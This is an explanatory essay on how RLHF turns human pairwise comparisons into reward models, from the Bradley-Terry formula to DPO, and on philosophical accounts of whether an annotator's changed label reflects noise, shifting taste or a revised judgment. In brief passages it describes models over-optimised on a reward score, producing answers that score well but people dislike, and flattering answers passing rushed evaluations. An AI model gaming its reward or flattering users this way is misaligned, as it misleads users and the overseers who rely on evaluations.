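# Modelling human preferences from pairwise comparisons: fixed tastes or revisable judgments

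## How human comparisons are used to train AI models

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two options is better, or which one the person would choose. Psychologists have used such judgments since the 1920s to measure qualities that have no natural unit. AI developers now use them to train language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these picks to build a model that scores answers as a substitute for human approval, then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores.

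The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually treats each pick as a slightly noisy reading of a preference the person already had. But people change their picks, sometimes because they misread the first time and sometimes because they think it over and no longer agree with their first pick.

### The four steps of RLHF

RLHF starts with a language model that has learned to write by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of text. Developers have usually trained it further on examples of good answers.

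First, the model writes two or more replies to the same request, and an annotator, a person who compares or rates model answers to produce training data, chooses between them. The recorded choice is called a label. Annotators follow written instructions that outsiders rarely see. The instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, are an exception. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes pages of advice on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. He says a typical contract for this kind of data costs about $500,000, and that buyers throw out much of the first batches while they narrow down their goals and methods. So developers often start without a settled idea of which judgments they want.

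Second, the developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score, so that preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, calculates the chance that a person prefers one answer over another from the difference between the two answers' scores. Developers build the reward model so that they can score answers no annotator has read. According to Lambert, this single score reflects an answer's helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the design of the screen used for the comparison.

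Third, developers use the reward model's scores to train the language model. The language model answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because too much training on the score tends to produce answers that score well but that people dislike. One common variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

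The last step is testing. Developers check the reward model against labels they didn't use to fit it, run the finished language model on standard test questions, and ask people to compare its answers with those of other models. These human comparisons have become a business. Arena, a company that grew out of a public site where visitors compare answers from two models, was earning revenue at a rate of roughly $100 million a year by 2026, according to Lambert.

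These tests can miss many problems. A reward model may predict held-out labels accurately and still be a poor target for training, and Lambert calls its accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". If rushed annotators favour flattering answers when they label the training data, a new group of equally rushed annotators will probably favour them when testing the finished model, and the model will pass.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

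People who can't write a good poem can often tell which of two poems is better. This is the basic reason to collect human judgments rather than example answers written by people. It doesn't explain why annotators should compare answers, since they could instead rate each one out of five.

Annotators who score answers individually have to invent the scale as they go. One may give an answer a four where another gives it a three, and the same annotator may grow stricter over an afternoon. Comparing two answers requires no scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they assign a value to a single thing, and later research on essay marking has given his claim some support.

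*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write documents at three levels of quality for each of 30 realistic legal tasks, using different prompts to make some versions deliberately worse. Practising attorneys then compared pairs of documents and also scored single documents against a rubric, a list of written criteria with points attached. The rankings from the comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 would be a perfect match, while the correlation for the rubric scores was 0.150. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the rubric scoring.

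The gap is large, but the study has two limitations. The researchers set the "correct" order through their prompts, so a rubric that picked up some other real difference in quality would have got no credit for it. A rubric is also a checklist, so the findings apply less directly to a plain mark out of five.

When the study measured judgments one at a time, comparisons scored only 0.669 and rubrics 0.542, while chance would give about 0.5. A single comparison by an experienced lawyer was therefore a fairly weak guide to the intended order. The excellent ranking came from pooling about fifty comparisons per task.

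Comparisons also lose information. A label records which answer won but not why, and Yang and colleagues point out that pooled comparisons are hard to break down into criteria that anyone could reuse or audit. Some developers ask annotators how strong their preference is. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better", with no middle option, so an annotator who saw no difference between the answers still had to favour one. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward model, so strong and weak preferences count the same.

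### What human comparisons still do in 2026

Human comparison is no longer the only source of reward, and for many skills it is no longer the main one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three approaches. One is RLHF, and another bases the reward on a check that a program can run, such as whether a mathematics answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. The third uses a rubric to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended requests. An AI judge decides how well the answer meets each written criterion and combines the results into a single reward, so the quality of the reward depends on the quality of the judge.

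Some comparisons are now made without a person judging them. A developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and record the correct one as preferred. The developer can also ask a model to describe the ocean twice, once with an instruction to use only lowercase letters and once without it, and use a short program to check which answer is all lowercase. Lambert notes that in narrow areas like these, automatic pairs can work better than pairs that a person has judged for quality.

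The remaining requests involve judgments nobody can write a check for, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder. For these, Yang and colleagues describe rubrics and preferences as the two dominant kinds of training signal, and they cite work in which models trained on rubrics followed instructions better than models trained on preferences. Researchers have also used rubrics to generate artificial preference data, and preference data to train systems that write rubrics. Doubts about what comparisons mean can therefore also apply to training that doesn't use comparisons directly.

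It is hard to establish how much weight the leading companies give to human comparisons. According to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the later stages of training for the Gemini 3 Pro family used human-preference data, along with examples of instructions and data for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions crowd workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", among other tasks. It also describes the later training as aimed at behaviour that fits the values in a written constitution, so the workers' choices are at most one influence among several. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training section for the model that followed in November. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers conversations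 with users of its products and material created by experienced professionals, but does not mention comparisons.

At least two of the three companies still collect human preferences. None of these documents says how many comparisons were used or what share of the training relied on them, so outsiders cannot tell how much those preferences shape the result.

### One annotator, two answers

Suppose a user pastes in a business plan and asks for comments. Answer A is warm praise for the idea and the clear writing. Answer B is a polite warning that, by the plan's own figures, costs exceed revenue. An annotator picks A. An hour later she sees the same pair again and, having thought about it, picks B.

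The developer has no automatic way to check which label is right. A calculation can show that the business would lose money, but not how much encouragement a good answer should contain. The developer also sees only the two contradictory labels, which could have come about in quite different ways.

She may have made a slip, such as skimming answer B or clicking the wrong button at the end of a long shift. If so, she favoured B all along, and the first label is an ordinary error.

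The rater may have found the two answers almost equally good. She values both encouragement and accuracy, and each time she picks one answer over the other for no important reason. If so, neither label is wrong, but either one alone would exaggerate how much she prefers the answer she picked.

Her taste may have changed. A taste here means a liking that a person has before anyone asks and that needs no reasons. She may have been in the mood for warmth at ten o'clock and tired of it by eleven, in which case both labels were accurate when she gave them.

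Or she may have come to a better judgment. The first time, she responded to the tone. Then she realized that someone might put their savings into this plan and would need to hear about the losses before anything else. She would now call her first choice a mistake, although she misread nothing and clicked the answer she intended.

Finally, the setting may have changed her choice. Answer A may have been on the left the first time and on the right the second. In between, she may have worked through a batch of pairs about accounting errors, which left her alert to numbers. If she returned to the first setting, she might pick A again.

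These explanations can overlap. If she reread the instructions during the hour and noticed the word "truthful", the setting had changed, but she may also have found a reason she accepts. Lambert asks a related question, whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. Her first label might have reported what she liked, and her second what she thought the developer wanted.

A reward model fitted to both labels will tend to give the two answers roughly equal scores. That is fair if the answers were nearly tied. But if one label was a slip, the model gives the mistake as much weight as her actual preference, and if she has come to a better judgment, it gives the view she abandoned as much weight as the one she now holds.

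More questions would help separate the cases. After a near tie, a third comparison is a toss-up. After either a slip or an improvement in judgment, the rater should keep choosing B, but only the improvement should change how she handles other pairs. Having seen why the losses matter here, she should start looking for them in the next plan. She could also explain why if asked, but an ordinary label doesn't record that explanation.

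### Instability, disagreement and revision

Response instability is how often a person answers the same comparison differently on another occasion. It counts every changed answer regardless of the cause, so each of the five stories about the business plan adds one to the count. A developer can measure it only by showing the same pair to the same annotator more than once.

Annotators can disagree with each other even when each answers consistently. One might choose A every time and another B every time, and repeating the comparison would not bring them together. Lambert lists whether disagreement among annotators is noise or signal as an open question, and the answer probably depends on the request. Two people who disagree about a poem may just have different tastes, but two people may disagree about a business plan because only one of them checked the figures.

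Revision is a change of judgment made for a reason the person accepts, rather than because of a slip, fatigue or manipulation. It can happen without any disagreement between annotators. Ten of them might all choose A, learn that the plan loses money, and all choose B. The reason for a revision may also be a bad one. Our annotator might learn that the user already knows about the losses and wanted help only with the wording. In that case, the hour she spent thinking about the savings at stake led her away from the more useful answer.

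Random errors, aimless drift and reasoned changes of mind are easy to confuse in ordinary training data, because each appears as a pair of labels that do not match. The simplest approach is to treat every mismatch as noise and collect more labels so that the errors cancel. Lambert notes that preferences drift during and after labelling, while developers go on training with labels they collected earlier, which is one reason for concern about this approach. If the drift is aimless, averaging may still be sensible. But if some of it comes from people finding reasons to reject their first answers, an average mixes judgments they stand by with judgments they have given up. The quick first judgments are also much cheaper to collect.

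The annotator's second answer may be another measurement of a fixed taste, to be averaged with the first, or it may be a correction that should replace the first and perhaps change what the model learns about other business plans. Whether such revisions should change what a model learns about people's values depends partly on how often they occur and partly on what a preference is.

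## What a preference is: taste, evaluation or answer made on the spot

When an annotator picks answer A at ten o'clock and answer B at eleven, whether her preference has changed depends on what a preference is. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about that. Some identify the preference with the picks themselves. Others think it is a state of mind behind the picks, but differ over whether she had it before anyone asked her to choose.

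### A pattern of choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by what they choose, without guessing at what goes on in their heads. Economists call this approach revealed preference. Ferreira and Gravel (2024) set out the usual definitions in *Revealing preference discovery*. A menu is the set of options open to a person. If she chooses x from a menu that also contains y, she reveals a weak preference for x over y, meaning she ranks x at least as high as y. If she does not also choose y from that menu, her preference for x is strict. Her choices are inconsistent if she reveals a weak preference for x over y from one menu and a strict preference for y over x from another.

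Economists often record such choices as a function that gives one chosen option for each menu. Ferreira and Gravel point out that this function leaves out when each choice was made. Our annotator saw the menu {A, B} twice and chose differently, so no such function fits her choices, and no single strict ranking explains them. An economist could allow ties and describe her as indifferent, or record the times and say that she preferred A at ten and B at eleven, and her two choices are consistent with both descriptions.

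On the revealed preference account, a preference depends only on behaviour. A choice can't misreport a preference because there is no separate preference behind it, so even an accidental click reveals one. Anyone who thinks a label can be wrong therefore needs a different account of preference.

In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that the approach fails even within economics, because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In an example he borrows from Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli despite having opposite preferences. Vincent likes it best, while Tony would rather be at Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed.

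People also have preferences about things they can't choose. A voter can't choose who wins, but her preference about the winner explains her vote. Her past vote between two candidates helps predict her vote between two new ones only if it is evidence of what she thinks about policies and personalities. Similarly, when developers use a label on answers about one business plan to score answers about another, the label helps only if it is evidence of something more general, such as how much the annotator cares about the user's money.

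### A ranking by everything the person thinks relevant

Hausman defines a preference as a subjective total comparative evaluation, meaning a person's ranking of options by everything they think relevant. He starts from the economists' assumption that preferences, beliefs and constraints together determine choice. If they do, a person's preferences must already reflect every other influence on the choice, including moral commitments.

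The ranking is subjective because it concerns the options as the person understands them, so it can change when her beliefs do. It is total because it combines narrower rankings, such as how much she would enjoy each option and how much each would benefit her uncle. It need not be selfish, since someone can prefer that a party win the Senate while believing the result won't affect her own interests.

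A total ranking need not be careful. Hausman allows that parts of it may rest on whim, that the person may have overlooked something important, and that it "might collapse upon more careful reflection". Such a preference can therefore be mistaken, in that it can rest on a false belief or leave out something the person would count as relevant. Our annotator may have made one total evaluation at ten o'clock and a different one at eleven.

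Erik Angner objects that this account requires economists to accept an implausible psychology. People would have to weigh an enormous number of considerations to produce complete and consistent rankings, and he thinks cognitive science has more or less refuted the idea that they do. He adds that the economists who built the post-war theory deliberately refused to explain where preferences come from, and that economics doesn't need a definition of preference.

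Hausman agrees that nobody could do all this weighing. He treats complete and consistent preferences as an idealisation that is reasonable in limited settings, such as choosing from a short list of cars. He uses "evaluation" to mean only a ranking that influences choice, whatever its source and however unstable or irrational. He admits that some of his earlier wording invited Angner's reading. He thinks the post-war economists were wrong about what their own practice required.

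This answers the objection, but it also makes "evaluation" less demanding than the word suggests, because a gut reaction counts as one if it is what moves the person. Hausman can explain how the annotator might have been wrong at ten o'clock, but his account gives no reason to think that her answer at eleven was correct.

Johanna Thoma raises a different objection. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, assumes that a preference holds in every context, but ordinary preferences change with context. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning for the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A preference that held in every context would have to compare complete states of the world, including the meeting and her nerves, and Thoma doubts that anyone has such preferences in mind. She concludes that decision theorists should understand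 preferences as actual or hypothetical choices. Her answer to the pizza example is to list only the options a person believes are available, which excludes Pizza Vesuvio from Tony's options.

Hausman replies that choices are no more finely described than thoughts. An observer sees someone choose coffee one day and tea another, and the next cup of tea may be for a sore throat. Theorists can add as much context as the problem needs and accept the rest as idealisation. If Tony's menu depends on his beliefs, observers can no longer infer it from his behaviour. Hausman also holds that a disposition to choose x if one believed x was available is already a mental preference. He accepts Guala's point that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in a broader sense, so his account covers only humans. I see no reply to his argument about hypothetical choice in the case of human annotators.

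Thoma's example still matters for labelling, because "Which answer is better?" is as coarse as "Coffee or tea?" Suppose that at ten o'clock the annotator imagined the answers going to a proud beginner, and at eleven to someone about to spend their savings. She compared the answers for two situations, and may not have changed her mind about either.

### An answer put together on the spot

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often form a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. His main evidence is that asking for the same preference in two ways can produce different answers. If people read their answers off a ranking in their heads, the method shouldn't matter, just as a pan balance and a sliding scale agree about which of two objects is heavier.

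In a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average. Participants chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose each bet about half the time, but priced the riskier bet higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher.

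Economists suspected that the experiments were flawed. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws and designed their own experiments to address them, but the reversals persisted. Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later found that only 10% of reversals came from circular preferences, while the other 90% came from the switch between choosing and pricing. People give extra weight to the size of the prize when they set a price, because both are amounts of money, and to whatever feature they consider most important when they choose, because it gives them a good reason for their choice.

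Comparing two answers and rating each one separately may measure different things. In one problem Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. An annotator might similarly choose a more accurate answer over a warmer one when comparing them, because accuracy is easy to justify, but give the warmer one a higher mark when she rates each alone.

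A constructed preference depends on the person, the question and the setting. The person has no stored original to misreport, but can still construct the preference carelessly. Slovic agrees that designers of environmental surveys should work as "architects" who help build a defensible answer, rather than "archaeologists" who dig one up. His claim that preferences are constructed is mainly about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs or surgical treatments. A person may well like coffee before anyone asks about it.

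### A preference that practice uncovers

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Plott proposed that people discover their preferences. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001) summarise this view in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*. They write that people have coherent underlying preferences but need opportunities and incentives to learn which actions satisfy them. On this view, the underlying preferences don't depend on the question and can't be mistaken, but early choices can be, and experience should correct them.

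Some evidence suggests that choices become more consistent with experience. Slovic reports that economists finally eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Ferreira and Gravel cite several experiments in which choices became more consistent with practice, though they call the overall evidence mixed. But Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls that in experiments he ran with colleagues, violations of the standard theory often persisted after repeated, paid experience.

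People can also settle on an answer without discovering a preference they already had. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, asked 200 students how much they would need to be paid to drink a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade. He assigned them at random to small markets, where they gave their prices in six rounds and saw the market price after each. The students moved towards the price in their own market. Differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in prices in the first round and 57% in the last. If the students had been discovering fixed preferences, average prices should have stayed similar across the markets.

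In *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that people may stop experimenting before they find what they would like best, because trying something new means giving up something else. Their choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily at their true preferences. An annotator whose labels become more consistent over several months may have discovered what she values or learned what her reviewers accept.

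Kahneman criticised Plott for assuming that people are rational underneath and using psychology only to explain their errors. But he thought people could sometimes tell which of their conflicting answers was more truly theirs. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman described asking people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one, and whether they would buy one after losing its price in cash. People who answered the lost-ticket question first often switched from not buying to buying at the second question. Those who started with the lost cash stuck with buying. He took this as a sign that people trusted their answer to the cash question more. These were informal observations, and Sugden doubts that people have stable views about which answers express their true selves.

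### A preference that follows from reasons

In *Where do preferences come from?*, the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2010) model how preferences form and change. In their model, a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options she focuses on, called the motivationally salient properties, and on her weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. The salient properties can change from one moment to the next, and her preferences can change with them, but the weighing relation stays the same.

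In symbols, let M be the set of properties that are salient to her. She ranks option x at least as high as option y when

{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has},

where ≥ stands for her weighing relation.

In the business plan example, suppose answer A warmly praises the user and answer B warns about the losses. The annotator ranks an answer that does both highest, then one that only warns, then one that only praises, and last one that does neither. If she is attending only to praise at ten o'clock, she sees praise in A and nothing relevant in B, so she picks A. If she is also attending to warnings at eleven, she compares praise alone with a warning alone and picks B. Her pick has reversed, although she still weighs praise and warnings the same way.

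The model makes two assumptions. If two options have the same salient properties, the person is indifferent between them. And if a new property becomes salient but neither option has it, her preference between them stays the same. Dietrich and List prove that, given a technical condition on which sets of properties can be salient, these assumptions hold exactly when a single weighing relation can represent all her preferences.

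A model this flexible could fit almost any behaviour, since a researcher can always say that some other property became salient. Dietrich and List reply that it becomes testable once the researcher commits to further assumptions. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, a person can sort options into at most eight levels, because three properties can be present or absent in only eight combinations.

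Preferences of this kind can go wrong if the person weighs properties badly or attends to the wrong ones. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), Dietrich and List distinguish motivating reasons, which affect what a person prefers, from normative reasons, which bear on what she ought to prefer. The danger to others is a normative reason against driving recklessly, even for a driver who isn't motivated by it. The model doesn't provide a standard for judging which reasons are good. A thoughtful reader and a skilful advertiser could both make a new property salient, and the model would represent the two changes in the same way.

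### What to expect from the annotator

The accounts lead to different expectations in the business plan example. None of them was written about annotators, so the entries below are extrapolations. Suppose the annotator first picked A, the warm answer.

| Account | Same pair an hour later | Reworded: "Which answer would help this user more?" | After learning that the user will invest their savings |
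|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | A, if one strict ranking explains her choices | A, if the menu is still {A, B} | No prediction without further assumptions |
| Hausman | A, if her beliefs and concerns are unchanged | A, unless she now understands the options differently | B, if the news changes her overall ranking |
| Slovic | Probably A in the same setting, less surely in a new one | Quite possibly B, as the wording suggests new reasons | Probably B while she has the savings in mind |
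| Plott | May vary at first, then settle with practice | Wording matters less as she gains experience | B, if this helps her see what she wanted all along |
| Dietrich and List | A, while the same properties are salient | B, if the wording makes the warning salient and she weighs it above warmth | B, on the same condition |

A developer would learn little from repeating the pair once, since every account can be adjusted to fit either answer. Rewording the question is more informative. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, allow context to change which properties a person attends to, or to be one of the properties she cares about. If the new wording only draws her attention to the warning, she may go back to A when the old wording returns. If she has discovered a stable preference for B, as Plott's view allows, she should keep choosing B under either wording.

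### What the axioms of rational choice leave open

The best-known formal standard of rational preference doesn't rule out a rational person reversing a preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published it in 1944, and it concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Modern textbooks usually state it as four axioms.

Completeness requires a person to rank any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, she ranks x at least as high as z. Suppose another answer, C, both praises the user and warns about the losses, and she prefers C to B and B to A. Continuity requires that she be indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble between C and A at some probability. Independence requires that if she prefers B to A,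 she also prefers a coin toss between B and C to a coin toss between A and C. The same must hold for any other option in place of C and any other odds.

If her preferences satisfy all four, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Suppose she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of C and a 30% chance of A. If C has a utility of 1 and A has a utility of 0, then B has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer, but the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are not.

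The axioms apply to her preferences at one time. At ten o'clock she might have given A and C a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0. Those preferences can satisfy all four axioms, and so can her different preferences at eleven. The axioms don't require the two sets to match, and they provide no way to tell which is better. Hausman lists stability over the period being studied as a separate assumption that economists make in practice. It is convenient for predicting behaviour, but people aren't irrational just because they change their minds.

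Changing one's mind can cost money. If someone pays ten cents to swap answer B for answer A and later pays ten cents to swap back, she has lost twenty cents and has B again. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that they could keep taking money from people who persisted in their preference reversals. A person who revises her view once and keeps to it avoids these repeated losses.

Standard theory can handle some changes of mind. Dietrich and List explain that it keeps a person's fundamental preferences about final outcomes fixed, but lets her preferences between uncertain prospects change as she learns what they are likely to lead to. If the annotator learns that the user plans to invest their savings, she can switch to B while caring about money and encouragement as before. The original example is harder to describe this way, because between ten and eleven she thought of something that hadn't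 occurred to her, without reading anything new. In the standard model she could only have adjusted the probability of a possibility she was already considering.

Why a label changed affects how far a reward model can generalize from it. A change due to a fact about this user may be of little use in predicting other users' preferences, but if she had overlooked a reason, that reason should apply to other plans too.

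### Comparative, revisable and stable preferences

A preference is comparative if it ranks one option against another, and revisable if the person would change it for a reason she accepts. Neither property implies the other. Someone who likes vanilla better than chocolate has a comparative preference that an argument is unlikely to change. Someone who judges that a business plan will lose money isn't comparing it with anything, but she might change her mind if one figure were corrected. Asking for pairwise comparisons therefore guarantees comparative answers but doesn't show whether people would revise them.

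Economists often blur this distinction by using one word for both cases. Chapman and Gneezy (2024), for instance, treat "preferences" and "tastes" as synonyms when they discuss how people discover or acquire them. Tastes in the narrower sense need no reasons and can be unstable. Someone who usually wants two scoops of ice cream may want only one after a large dinner. A preference based on reasons can last for decades if the reasons still hold and the person still accepts them.

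An annotator who picks B twenty times in a row might like blunt writing, or she might be worried about the user's savings. Her labels would look the same either way. If she learned that the user already knew about the losses, a taste for bluntness would give her no reason to switch, but concern for the savings might.

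## How a reward model is fitted to comparisons

Reward models rely on the nearly century-old idea that a person's inconsistency makes it possible to put options on a scale. If an annotator picks answer B over answer A three times in four, the proportion can measure the distance between the two answers as well as their order. If she picks B every time, her labels show that she ranks it higher but not by how much.

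### Thurstone's varying impressions

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that the same observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions. Thurstone concluded that the impression an object makes varies. For example, a handwriting sample looks a little better at some moments than at others, and the observer picks whichever sample looks better at the time. A sample's place on the scale is the impression it makes most often.

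In the simplest version of his law, every object's impressions vary by the same amount, and the impression of one object has no influence on the impression of the other. Then

S₁ − S₂ = √2 × z

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two objects on the scale. The number z comes from the share of judgments that favour the first object: it is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the curve below it. If the first object wins 75 times in 100, z is 0.67 and the objects are 0.95 apart, in units of the spread of a single object's impressions. If it wins 50 times, they are in the same place. If it wins all 100, the formula gives no finite distance.

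Thurstone called this scale "at best an artificial construct". He defined it as whatever spacing makes the impressions follow a normal curve, and did not claim to have discovered that curve in people's minds.

Thurstone's law originally described one observer who judges each pair many times. To apply it to a group in which each person judges each pair once, he had to assume that impressions vary across people as they do within one person. He thought this assumption was probably safe for lifted weights but less certain for handwriting or essays, where it holds "if the group is not split in some curious way". Developers who pool labels from many annotators make the same assumption about much more contentious material.

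### The Bradley-Terry formula

Ernst Zermelo introduced the formula that most reward models use in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give it in two equivalent forms. The first assigns each option a positive strength, γ:

P(A beats B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

An answer with strength 3 beats an answer with strength 1 three times in four. The second form replaces each strength with its natural logarithm, r = ln γ, which is the score:

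P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1.10 gives 75% and a gap of 2.20 gives 90%. The score gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so if A wins three times for each time B wins, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10.

Thurstone's idea that impressions vary leads to the same formula. Suppose the annotator's impression of each answer is its score plus a random amount, ε, and she picks the answer that makes the better impression. She picks A when r_A + ε_A is greater than r_B + ε_B, that is, when ε_B − ε_A is less than r_A − r_B. If each ε is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, she picks A with probability exactly σ(r_A − r_B). Thurstone's simplest version differs only in drawing ε from a normal distribution.

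### How one comparison moves two scores

The developer has the labels and wants the scores. The usual method, maximum likelihood, looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Write x for the request, y⁺ for the answer the annotator chose, y⁻ for the one she rejected, and r(x, y) for the score of answer y to request x. The model gives the recorded label a probability of σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these numbers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives a loss, a quantity for the computer to make as small as possible:

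loss = − Σ ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The symbol Σ means a sum over all the comparisons. A label adds 0.69 to the loss if the two answers have equal scores, 0.11 if the chosen answer scores 2.20 higher, and 2.30 if it scores 2.20 lower.

The computer lowers the loss in small steps. Let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the label. Each step raises the winner's score by a small constant times (1 − p) and lowers the loser's score by the same amount, so surprising results move the scores more, as they do in chess ratings. Say the constant is 0.1 and both answers start at zero. If A wins, A goes up to 0.05 and B goes down to −0.05. Once A leads by 1.10, another win for A moves each score by only 0.025, while a win for B moves each by 0.075 the other way.

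If A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with B, training settles at a score gap of 1.10. At that gap, each A win pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.25 and each B win pushes them together with a strength of 0.75, so the totals cancel (75 × 0.25 = 25 × 0.75). If A won all 100, no comparison would push the scores together, and the gap would keep growing until the developer stopped training or added a penalty for large scores.

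### Three answers and only the gaps between them

For example, a request might have three answers, A, B and C. A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 75 of another 100. Nobody has compared A with C.

The gap between A and B is ln 3, and so is the gap between B and C. The gap between A and C is therefore 2 ln 3, or about 2.20, so the model predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time. This is equivalent to multiplying the odds, since three to one times three to one is nine to one. Thurstone's normal curve predicts 91% from the same data, so the choice between the two curves makes little difference here.

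The scores could be 2.20, 1.10 and 0, or 1.10, 0 and −1.10, or 102.20, 101.10 and 100. Every set gives the same three predictions, so the labels give no basis for choosing between them. Statisticians therefore pick a convention, such as making the scores average zero.

In a reward model, the arbitrary constant can differ from one request to the next. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any amount that depends only on the request changes neither the predicted choices nor the language model that would score best in training. So a poem that scores 5 isn't necessarily better than tax advice that scores 2, and three terrible answers to one request can have the same scores as three excellent answers to another.

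A gap of 1.10 between two scores always stands for odds of three to one that the person picks the higher-scored answer. But the gap measures how predictable the choice is, not how much the person cares about it. Someone who always picks the version without a typo, but hardly minds either way, produces a bigger gap than someone torn between two answers that matter a great deal to her.

### Scores for answers nobody has compared

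To score new answers, developers replace the list of scores with a function. They usually build it by taking a language model and adding a final layer that produces a single number, as Rafailov and colleagues describe. This network takes a request x and an answer y and calculates the score r(x, y) using its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers.

For each label, the network scores both answers, and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss. The network uses the same parameters to score every answer, so a label on one business plan also changes the scores of other plans, and perhaps of some poems. This sharing lets the reward model score answers that no annotator has seen.

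A reward model can give the lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem showing that this can happen when the model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. Fitting adjusts one set of weights for all the comparisons. If the two answers in the unanimous pair differ only in features that do little to reduce the total loss, the other comparisons determine the weights. The theorem does not show that this happens often.

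How well the scores predict preferences between new answers also depends on which answers people compared. For *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on pairs from one of the four, a general-purpose collection called UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback picked the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 74% and 75% for two models trained on mostly safety-related comparisons. The right answers came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with people.

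### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry formula. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the usual aim of RLHF, which is a high average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Write π_ref(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to request x, π(y|x) for the same probability after training, and β for the strength of the penalty. The best possible result is

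π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can be solved for the score:

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers to the same request. Both scores contain the same β ln Z(x), so it cancels. Putting what remains into the earlier loss gives

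loss = − Σ ln σ( β ln( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β ln( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

An answer's score is now β times the logarithm of the ratio between the model's current probability of writing it and its probability before this training. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model scores the rejected answer higher.

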